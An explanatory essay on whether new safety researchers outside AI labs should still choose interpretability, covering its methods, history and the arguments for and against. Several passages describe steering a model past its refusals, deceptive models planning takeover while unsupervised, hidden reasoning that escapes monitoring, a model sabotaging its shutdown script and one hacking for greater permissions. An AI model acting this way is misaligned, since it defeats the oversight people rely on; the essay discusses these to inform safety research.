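# Should new safety researchers outside AI labs still choose interpretability?

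## What interpretability is and why the choice is disputed

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use a model's internal numbers, and sometimes its written reasoning, to understand why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from work that observes only a model's output. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the specific internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour.

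Interpretability matters to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because good behaviour in a test proves little if the model can detect that it is being tested. Many newcomers to safety research want to work on interpretability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) now have their own interpretability teams. People therefore disagree about whether newcomers outside these labs should still choose the field, and whether funders should still pay for it.

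### How text becomes numbers

A language model predicts the next word of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, typically thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. One part of each layer, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds what it computes to the list it received, so a list *a* comes out as *a* + *f*(*a*), where *f*(*a*) is the layer's contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again.

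Parameters are the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate lists of numbers that the layers produce, and they differ with every text. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out both and see all the arithmetic, but nobody can tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

That ignorance follows from how developers make models. They show the model a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual word, and use a standard procedure to adjust every parameter slightly towards a better guess. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and later do something similar with answers that human raters liked. No step requires anyone to know how the model arrives at its answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows his co-founder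 Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In ordinary software, by contrast, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote that line in.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists, who face a similar problem with worse tools. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, rerun the model under exactly the same conditions, change one thing and see what follows. Most of their methods also rely on one finding about how models represent concepts. If we treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the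 more strongly the concept is present. Nanda calls this a very useful rule of thumb but doubts that it holds everywhere.

### Looking inside: one harmful request, five methods

Suppose a user asks a model for an email that will trick an office worker into giving up her password, and the model refuses. Before the refusal, its internal computation represented the request as harmful. Researchers have several ways to find where that representation is and what form it takes.

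The simplest is a probe. The researcher collects a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, runs them through the model and saves the activations *a* at some layer. She then fits a simple classifier to them: a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w* · *a* + *b* is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe can then score any new request while the model is processing it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team tried this on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply where it would normally refuse, and that the activations still showed the request was harmful even when the model complied. A probe shows only that information is present, and the model might not use it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from presence alone.

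Activation patching tests whether the model uses a piece of information. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, say the password trick and a polite reminder to change one's password, and records the model's activations on both. She then runs the trick prompt again, but overwrites one chunk of the activations, such as those of a single layer at a single token, with the same chunk from the polite prompt. If the refusal disappears, it depended on something in the chunk she replaced. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the relevant information travels. In Nanda's example for 80,000 Hours, one part of the model is made to process "Michael Jordan" while the rest processes "Babe Ruth". If that part stores the athlete's sport, the model's answer changes to basketball.

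With steering, the researcher changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. She can find the direction by subtracting the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. She then replaces the activations *a* with *a* + *αv* while the model runs, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets how hard to push. A push along a "refusal" direction makes a model decline even innocent requests, and a push the other way makes it comply with the password trick. Andy Arditi, a trainee whom Nanda supervised, led the paper that found such a direction. In the best-known case of steering, Anthropic turned up the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

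All of this assumes that the researcher knows what she is looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant for cases where she does not. Researchers first hoped to read models one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's computation, but most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons, with the concepts overlapping. An SAE is a separate network trained to undo the overlap. It rewrites each list of activations *a* as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, and its training penalises it both for reconstructing *a* badly and for using many non-zero weights at once. Each direction *d* with its weight *f* is a feature. On the password request, one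 feature might be active for fraud, another for impersonating a colleague, and another for office email. The SAE does not label its features, so a person or another AI system has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and guess what they share.

Researchers want features that people can understand, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, but understandability has no mathematical definition, so they optimise for sparsity, which has one, and hope that sparse features will be understandable. They often are. The number of features is still daunting. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

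Researchers use circuit tracing to follow how features in early layers affect features in later ones, until they have a chain from prompt to answer. In Amodei's example, a model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. For the password request, a traced circuit might run from features for "trick" and "password" through one for fraud to one for refusal. This would tell the researcher more than a probe could, because it would show which features the refusal depends on and perhaps which rewording would get past it. For this tracing, researchers often use transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate what a layer computes as well as what it contains.

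### Does reading the model's own reasoning count?

Many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On the password request, it might include a line such as "the user seems to want to deceive an employee". A researcher can read this without access to the model's activations, and sometimes it is enough to explain the model's behaviour. In a demonstration by Palisade Research, a model working through a set of easy maths problems was told halfway through that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of Nanda's team, read the chain of thought and found that the model was treating finishing the problems as its instructions. He then varied the prompt, and the sabotage stopped completely when the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.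 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team had expected to need its more elaborate tools, but ended the project there.

Researchers disagree about whether reading a model's chain of thought counts as interpretability. Nanda uses the term "black box interpretability" and counts anything that yields understanding, though he notes that some listeners wouldn't count even probes. His team's manifesto, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, lists reading the chain of thought, probing and steering among the simple methods to try first. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, classes reading written reasoning as a black-box method and contrasts it with white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. He separates the two because newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found this in its Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported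 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

How interpretability is defined affects the dispute over whether to choose it as a career. Under the narrow definition, interpretability researchers need white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internals. Outsiders have this only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Under the broad definition, much of the work needs little more than a model that shows its reasoning, and someone who "leaves interpretability" to study why models misbehave may still be doing interpretability. The broad definition is more useful here because at least one of the large lab teams now works that way.

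### From a handful of people to hundreds

Researchers were looking inside neural networks decades before anyone did it for safety. Barez and colleagues trace this research back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept over many units. Their history continues with image studies in 2014, which found edge detectors in a network's early layers, and many probing studies between 2016 and 2019, in which linguists and computer scientists tested whether language models encode grammar. These communities mostly worked separately, and the name "mechanistic interpretability" came to cover them later, as they converged.

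The safety-minded part of the field owes a great deal to Chris Olah. He tried to work out completely how image models function, first at Google and then at OpenAI, and showed, for instance, how a car detector combines wheel detectors in the lower part of its view with other evidence in the upper part. He and Amodei then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. By Amodei's account, the founders made interpretability central to the company from the start and applied it to language models. Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading the Google DeepMind team. OpenAI also has a team, which Nanda was recommending to job-seekers in 2025.

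The field also grew outside the labs during this time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, described growth from "a handful" of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds in 2025. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three publication venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. That count must miss a fair amount, since researchers in this field publish much of their work as blog posts. Researchers inside and outside the labs often write together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, and from nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI.

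Meanwhile the labs changed their goals for interpretability. The early hope, now called ambitious interpretability, was to reverse-engineer a model completely, or so nearly that nothing dangerous could hide in the remainder. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given this up in favour of pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem, uses the simplest method that works and measures success on a task. A year later Lindsey reported a similar turn at Anthropic, towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent misconduct by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real organisations, had made it urgent to find out what a model was doing when it acted.

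The ambitious programme is still alive. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its own founding evidence. Its author, Nick Cammarata, works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability. He claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for those jumbled neurons. In the old image model that persuaded the field, he blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. In a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary audit suggests that roughly 90% of what he calls "neuron poles" have one main job. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs to untangle them. Some OpenAI staff greeted the essay as a historic event, while several interpretability researchers thought it merely fine. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi called the work solid but partly overstated, with no like-for-like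 comparison behind the most striking jump in the numbers. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it.

As of late 2026, the best-funded interpretability teams have lowered their aims, but a start-up argues that the earlier aims may still be achievable.

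### Who is choosing, and between what

The newcomer in this dispute has some technical ability but little or no record in safety research, and she cares more about reducing the risks from AI than about any particular subject. She might be finishing a degree or leaving a job in software or finance. She would work at a university, a nonprofit or a start-up, on her own, or in a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months. She has no offer from a frontier lab. Someone with such an offer faces a different decision, because she can work on models that outsiders aren't allowed to inspect. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is sometimes blurry, since lab staff mentor many MATS trainees and an outsider at Goodfire could become an insider if a lab acquired the company.

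The funder is a foundation, a government programme or an individual donor with a limited budget for safety research. Funders choose between people and projects rather than between fields, as the newcomer does, and they have to consider who else would pay. A frontier lab covers its own team's salaries, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire before it had a product, so a grant makes the most difference when it supports work that neither labs nor investors would fund.

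Both of them can go wrong by confusing questions that have different answers. One is whether the world is safer with the field of interpretability than without it, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. Another is whether one more researcher in the field is valuable, which depends on what economists call marginal value. If a field with *n* researchers achieves *V*(*n*), a newcomer adds *V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*), which can be small even when *V*(*n*) is large.

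A field's total value can differ greatly from the value of adding one person to it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a field's output grows with the square root of its headcount, so that interpretability achieves 10√*n* units with 400 people and a smaller safety field achieves 6√*n* with 36. Interpretability then produces 200 units and the smaller field 36, but one more person adds about 0.25 units to interpretability and about 0.5 to the smaller field. If interpretability achieved 20√*n* instead, the two additions would be about equal, so crowding alone does not settle which field gains more from a new researcher. The real curves, including the right exponent, are unknown, and returns may hardly diminish at all in a field where researchers keep discovering new problems. Replacement matters too, because when several equally good applicants compete for one vacancy, whoever gets it adds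 little that the runner-up would not have added.

Nanda's advice shows that a person can consistently give different answers to these two questions. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants more talented people in interpretability, but also that someone who is indifferent between fields should probably choose a more neglected one, meaning one that gets little work relative to its importance. Because he runs an interpretability team, the second piece of advice goes against his interest and deserves some extra weight. His manifesto, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also makes a claim about the margin, calling for more researchers in industry and academia to take the pragmatic approach. That advice concerns how to do interpretability and leaves open how many people should do it.

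A researcher outside the labs may contribute less than a lab employee would, because she has less computing power and no access to the internals of unreleased models. She may instead contribute something an employee cannot, because she is free to check a lab's claims and publish what she finds. Amodei thinks interpretability is a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. His company recruits in the field and invests in interpretability start-ups, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can test his claim about resources by looking at what outsiders have achieved.

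People give three answers to this question. Some say newcomers should choose another field, because interpretability already draws more people than it can use well and they would contribute more where fewer people are working. Others say newcomers should still choose interpretability, because its central problems remain open, outsiders can work on many of them cheaply, and the labs should not be the only ones able to look inside their models. A third group says newcomers should choose based on their own fit and the kind of work on offer rather than the field, because people differ greatly in what they are good at and projects within a field differ greatly in their worth.

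## The case for choosing another field

In its strongest form, the argument that newcomers should choose another field has four premises:

1. Interpretability attracts more people than its importance warrants.
2. Lab teams have more computing power, better models and more senior staff than outsiders.
3. A newcomer outside the labs therefore mostly does work that somebody else would have done anyway.
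4. Other safety fields have fewer people and need them just as much.

If all four hold, the newcomer should choose one of the other fields, even if interpretability is the more important subject. If a project is worth *v* and somebody else would do it about as soon and as well with probability *q*, whoever takes it on adds only (1 − *q*)*v*. To use invented numbers, an interpretability project worth 10 units with *q* = 0.8 adds 2 units, while a project worth 6 in a quieter field with *q* = 0.3 adds 4.2. The argument has a weakness, because *q* is specific to a project, not a field. If a newcomer finds a question that nobody else would take up, its *q* is near zero even in a crowded field.

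Some critics also argue that interpretability is a weak way to reduce risk. If they are right, that is a reason to avoid the field even if no one else worked in it.

### Why so many people choose interpretability

Nanda thinks too many people choose interpretability, and many of the reasons he gives for its popularity have little to do with how much it reduces risk. He told 80,000 Hours that the field is "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that technically minded people can't leave it alone. Interpretability promises insight into powerful, alien AI models that nobody understands. He called this a romantic vision and said it appealed to him too.

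Nanda also credits good marketing. He thinks most safety researchers are bad at it but several interpretability researchers are good at it, and he treats it as a hobby himself. He contrasts this with AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Control researchers could present their work as a battle of wits with a possibly superhuman schemer, but they mostly haven't. Interpretability also produces striking results that spread quickly on Twitter, where he estimates that 95% of people never read past the first post in a thread and so miss the caveats.

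Interpretability is also easy for beginners to start. They can work through the ARENA tutorials, a set of coding exercises by Callum McDougall, and then try to replicate a paper using a free online notebook. Nanda calls the field shallow, meaning that newcomers need few concepts to follow the latest papers, and he advises against reading twenty of them before trying anything. Newer fields have less teaching material, and he gives control and the study of model organisms as examples. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

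All this has done some good, because it drew people into safety who would otherwise have worked on something else, possibly including Nanda himself. But he thinks a bias towards one field leads to a bad allocation of people. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) calls a similar problem "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. On this account, ease of entry explains why a field is popular but doesn't prove that it is too popular.

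*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) reports that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of the June 2023 ARENA course were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie saw people lose motivation after being rejected. These figures are three years old and show what people try first, which may differ from what they do later. ARENA also teaches interpretability, so its students had a reason to choose it.

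Nanda advises people who have no preference between fields to choose one more neglected than interpretability. Besides control and model organisms, he mentioned scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't fully judge themselves, and adversarial robustness, which tries to make systems withstand inputs designed to break them. He sometimes tells people to take an opportunity outside interpretability, and gave the example of Cody Rushing, a former trainee who went to work full time on control at Redwood Research. He makes an exception for people who are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else.

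He also pointed out that a field's growth is often limited by how fast teams can hire and how many people experienced researchers can mentor, rather than by interest. This strengthens the crowding argument, because an extra applicant to a popular programme may not add a researcher to the field.

### Would the labs do the work anyway?

Hardly anyone disputes that the labs have better resources. Wiblin says that to make SAEs for one family of models, Gemma 2, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. An outsider can't duplicate a project she can't afford, so she is most likely to repeat the labs' work if she picks a small, cheap version of a question they are already studying.

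A lab's incentives also affect which research it does. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) therefore reviews the safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and analyzes what these companies have reason to pursue.

Some people in the safety community think AI companies have strong incentives to pursue interpretability. They compare it to the American space programme, which at its peak took 4.4% of the federal budget. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the military had its own reasons to want the programme. A company that can see inside its models can likewise find where they are inefficient and make them more capable. If that is right, companies will pay for interpretability without help from charities, and idealistic outsiders who work on it may be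 speeding up the development of the systems they fear.

There is some evidence of commercial demand for interpretability. Amodei notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used to make them. He also notes that interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns that models find in DNA and protein data. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to sceptics, argues that the best techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. Segerie gives two examples of interpretability improving capabilities. Research on induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, informed better architectures. Engineers also made models run faster with a method much like the logit lens, which reads off a model's provisional answer at an intermediate layer.

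Other researchers doubt that commerce explains the field's popularity. Some argue that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major gain in capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Steering with SAEs, for instance, has no obvious advantage over other kinds of steering. They think people choose interpretability because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which many problems that may matter more for alignment lack. Defenders of the commercial argument answer that Chris Olah's work changed how many engineers think about neural networks, even if nobody can trace a product to it. But companies tend to underfund research whose benefits are spread so widely, so this influence is weak evidence that they would pay for it.

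The commercial argument is more convincing as a claim about careers. Interpretability teaches skills that well-paid machine learning jobs also require, so young researchers can enter the field without giving up the option of those jobs. People would therefore keep applying even if no company profited from the research. One sceptic of the commercial argument found this likely. He doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to capabilities work, but found it plausible that Anthropic does so when hiring junior researchers.

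Commercial interest matters to a newcomer or a funder only where it extends to the research that safety needs. A company has good reason to pay for a cheap probe that catches misuse, but much less reason to pay for a study that might embarrass it.

### Is full reverse-engineering a realistic aim?

The best-known recent criticism of interpretability as a research direction targets mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from their smallest parts; meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere.

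They also argue that a short explanation of a whole model must leave out too much. The parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth of that. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same job. A summary of only the main patterns omits the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model at once, but a much weaker one against explaining a single decision, such as why a model sabotaged a shutdown script.

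Their other argument is the field's record, which they describe as a series of exciting findings that didn't last:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could hardly have reflected what the model had learned.
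- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. When they switched to another dataset, it responded most strongly to quite different sentences.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task. Those parts did worse after a slight change to the task's format.

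Segerie makes a similar complaint about a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word in certain sentences, but not why it considers those two names. He estimates that explaining the circuit and the method properly would take a three-hour video.

Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is safe. Trying to find dangers by checking such a list is called enumerative safety, and Segerie thinks it is doomed. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is inclined to use them or just that it can recognise them. Dangerous abilities such as hacking also come from many harmless features working together.

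A later experiment supports him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, Anthropic used an SAE to study cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack its way to greater permissions on the computer where it was running. When the researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise what it shouldn't do. Someone who judged the features by their labels would have removed a safeguard. However, Anthropic used interpretability to discover this.

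These objections apply to reverse-engineering whole models, and Nanda now accepts much of this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, and that too much of the field was still trying, though he wanted some researchers to continue.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also reject only some interpretability research. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. It resembles the probing and steering described earlier, and it needs white-box access. Hendrycks has worked on it himself, so he is recommending his own line of research over a competitor. Their strongest example against SAEs is that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, but in the tests by Nanda's team that baseline was a probe,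 so the example supports only a narrow criticism of interpretability. A newcomer persuaded by their essay would have reason to avoid circuits and SAEs but could still work on interpretability under the broad definition.

### Would other methods do better?

Segerie's critique goes further, and some of it applies to any method that looks inside a model. He was responding to Nanda's list of 20 "theories of impact", or ways interpretability might reduce risk. He mainly argues that, for almost any goal on the list, another method would probably achieve it sooner. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, the researchers would probably have found out by ordinary prompting.

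Segerie's main test is deception, because many people enter interpretability to detect it. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. He also quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when it is inspected. It might behave well while it is supervised and start to plan a takeover only when it sees an opportunity. If so, even a perfect reading of its activations today would find no plot, whether researchers used a probe or a complete circuit diagram.

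Segerie preferred to steer AI development towards models that reason in readable English. He estimated about a 60% chance that the first human-level systems would need to write out their reasoning to carry out a dangerous plan, while Fabien Roger, who originated the idea, estimated 20%. Newer models have since shifted towards unwritten reasoning, which has weakened this part of his case. Under the broad definition, his proposal is also partly a choice between kinds of interpretability.

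Segerie also warns that interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control and by helping companies make capabilities research look responsible. Even complete understanding might not make AI safe, since atomic bombs are still dangerous though physicists understand them very well. These warnings cover the whole field, but most would apply equally to other technical safety research, as Segerie admits of several. He also says that he deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

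Pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge methods by whether they help with a real task, partly answers such complaints. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who start from interpretability methods may get worse results on the task than simpler techniques would, and may also learn little about how the model works, because they drop any line of research that doesn't improve the score. Newcomers who pick a method before a problem run this risk.

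### Which premises do opponents reject?

Opponents of this case most readily concede that interpretability is crowded. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie with a "strong disagree", but granted that if Segerie's figures for junior projects were right, people were probably overweighting interpretability. He rejected the claim that the direction is weak. Segerie was asking researchers to work backwards from a desired outcome, which Ngo thought was the wrong way to judge new science, since Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo sees fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback as good signs that a field will produce breakthroughs, but on the streetlight account they may only show that the field is easy to study.

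Ngo also questioned whether other fields need people as much. Segerie had listed alternatives, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and technical work for AI regulation, without arguing that they were valuable. He conceded that he had not argued for the value of governance and coordination work, and said he hoped to do so in a later post.

Nanda agrees that interpretability is crowded but denies that people can move between fields without loss. He also thinks the field is worth more than its critics say, with a high chance of being a "medium big deal". Amodei disputes the importance of the labs' greater resources because he thinks outsiders can do much of the work without huge computing power. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, reports that mechanistic interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to important and neglected problems outside their usual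 subject, so a newcomer could train in interpretability and then move to another field.

The premise about other fields is the least well supported of the four, partly because a field can need more people but lack the mentors and clear projects to make use of them. Some fields are neglected for this reason, and a beginner could spend a year in one and achieve very little. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) begins by noting that many AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks struggle to work out what to do. The case for leaving interpretability is strongest for someone who already has a supervisor or a definite project in a smaller field, and much weaker for someone who has neither and would be giving up a good interpretability project.

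## The case for still choosing interpretability

People who still recommend interpretability to newcomers rarely deny that it is popular, but they argue that far more work remains than current researchers can do, even as the labs' teams grow. Amodei made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

### Amodei's call to outside researchers

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the capabilities of AI models. He bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a check-up that reliably finds a model's problems, including any tendency to lie or seek power. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, the check-up would come at least three years too late. But he thinks each advance lets people diagnose more of a model's problems,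 so researchers who speed up the work reduce the risk even if they never finish it.

He called it an ideal time to join, because recent results on circuits had opened many directions in parallel. This partly answers the crowding argument, because a newcomer can then take a problem that nobody else has started. Anthropic had by then traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. But it was also trying to automate the tracing, so software could soon have taken over the work of a newcomer who planned to trace circuits by hand.

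Amodei wrote that the field needed "many more" academics and independent researchers, because much of the work is basic science that they can do cheaply. He also invited scientists from other fields, especially neuroscientists, who can collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains and apply some of what they learn to brains. He thought interpretability was more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community worked on it than if only a few companies did. But he thought parts of academia seemed resistant to the subject. He mentioned reports, which he did not vouch for, that a major machine learning conference had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what looked like a pretext.

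In the essay, Amodei called interpretability arguably more important than the constant stream of new models, but he did not compare it with control, scalable oversight or any other safety field, which is the comparison a newcomer needs. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, comes closer. It sets out four defences against AI systems that act against people's wishes. Interpretability comes second, after training models to have good values. The other two are monitoring models in use and coordinating through industry standards and law. He was most worried about the law and about the least responsible companies, which is a reason for someone equally good at research and policy to choose policy.

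### How much does his own interest matter?

Anthropic recruits in interpretability, so it has more people to hire if newcomers train in the field, and it can use outsiders' published methods for free. Amodei also said that the company would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that pay well for decisions they can explain. Strad, a recent graduate who blogs about AI safety, notes that Anthropic's first investment in a start-up was in Goodfire. Amodei would therefore have reason to make his call even if one more outsider did little for safety.

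This interest is a reason to give Amodei's judgement less weight, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more into interpretability, which could cost Anthropic money because they would compete with it for the same staff. Nanda recruits in the field too, yet he sends undecided newcomers elsewhere, so recruiters don't always advise people to join their own field. Outsiders can test Amodei's claim about computing power, but it is harder for them to judge his claim that new results had opened many directions, and he was praising his own company's results.

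### What Amodei asked of outsiders in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed another role for outsiders in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as evaluators embedded in frontier labs. Each lab would give a team from an independent organisation, such as the model-testing group METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for a law requiring qualified third parties to test the largest models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

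Not every evaluator needs to be an interpretability researcher, but if employee-like access includes a model's activations, evaluation teams will need people who can interpret them. A newcomer could learn to do this on open-weight models and then work on frontier models without joining a lab.

Amodei's main proposal was to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among his intended uses for the extra time. He hoped for another year or two, which would matter a great deal to someone who needs about that long to become a useful researcher.

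Amodei also wrote in his September essay that studying the alignment risks of 2023's models would have felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If so, experiments on very weak models may reveal little about dangerous ones, and an outsider can do less with modest computing power than his 2025 essay suggests.

### Why a lab's presence need not deter outsiders

Both the labs and outside organisations test the labs' models for dangerous capabilities, and hardly anyone in the safety community thinks the outside organisations should close because the labs do similar work. Some researchers reason the same way about interpretability. They think the labs' teams may be a reason to have somewhat fewer outside groups, but not none. Working outside a lab is also easier to justify in interpretability than in some other fields, because interpretability researchers can more often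 manage without the newest models or a great deal of computing power. Someone who wants to automate safety research with AI agents may need both, so she might do better to join a lab first.

The main reason to keep outside groups is that labs choose research to suit their own needs, which change. Amodei himself expects commercial competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks of AI systems acting on their own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites OpenAI, which revised its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security.

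Those examples concern safety rules, but the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also shifted towards work with nearer-term uses. If only two or three companies pursue a line of research, it can end when each of them changes strategy. Outside groups can keep it going, and they can take on questions that may take ten years to answer.

However, a lab may drop a line of research for good reasons, and a newcomer who takes up whatever the labs abandon may repeat their failures. She needs her own reason to think the lab gave up too early.

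Labs, unlike outside researchers, may also be tempted to train models to do well on their interpretability tools. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam for models. If developers train a model to produce good readings, it may learn to produce them while its faults remain, and the tools would then stop being an independent check. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training on the readings, and to avoid consulting them too often while adjusting one model's training. A company that is late with a product has a reason to ignore this advice. An outside researcher has no product to release, so she can study how quickly the readings become unreliable when developers use them in these ways, and publish results that are awkward for a lab.

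Labs also decide what to publish. Anthropic uses interpretability to audit new models before release, and its reports on them often run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), a blogger who grades AI companies on their documentation, points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a long report can still be incomplete. He quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outsiders who know the methods are better placed to notice missing experiments.

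These are good arguments against leaving interpretability entirely to the labs. They are weaker against the view that there are already enough outsiders, because the first few independent groups may be invaluable while the next person adds little. They also support only outsiders who check a lab's claims or continue a promising line of work that the lab has abandoned, not those who run a smaller version of the lab's current project.

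### Does the size of the problem favour this field?

Very few people work on AI safety at all, which is another argument for entering interpretability. If safety research is far too small for the problem, interpretability can have too large a share of the researchers and still need more. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people work on technical safety, 400 of them in interpretability, but the world needs 10,000, including 1,500 in interpretability. Interpretability would then have 40% of safety researchers when it should have 15%, but it would still need 1,100 more people.

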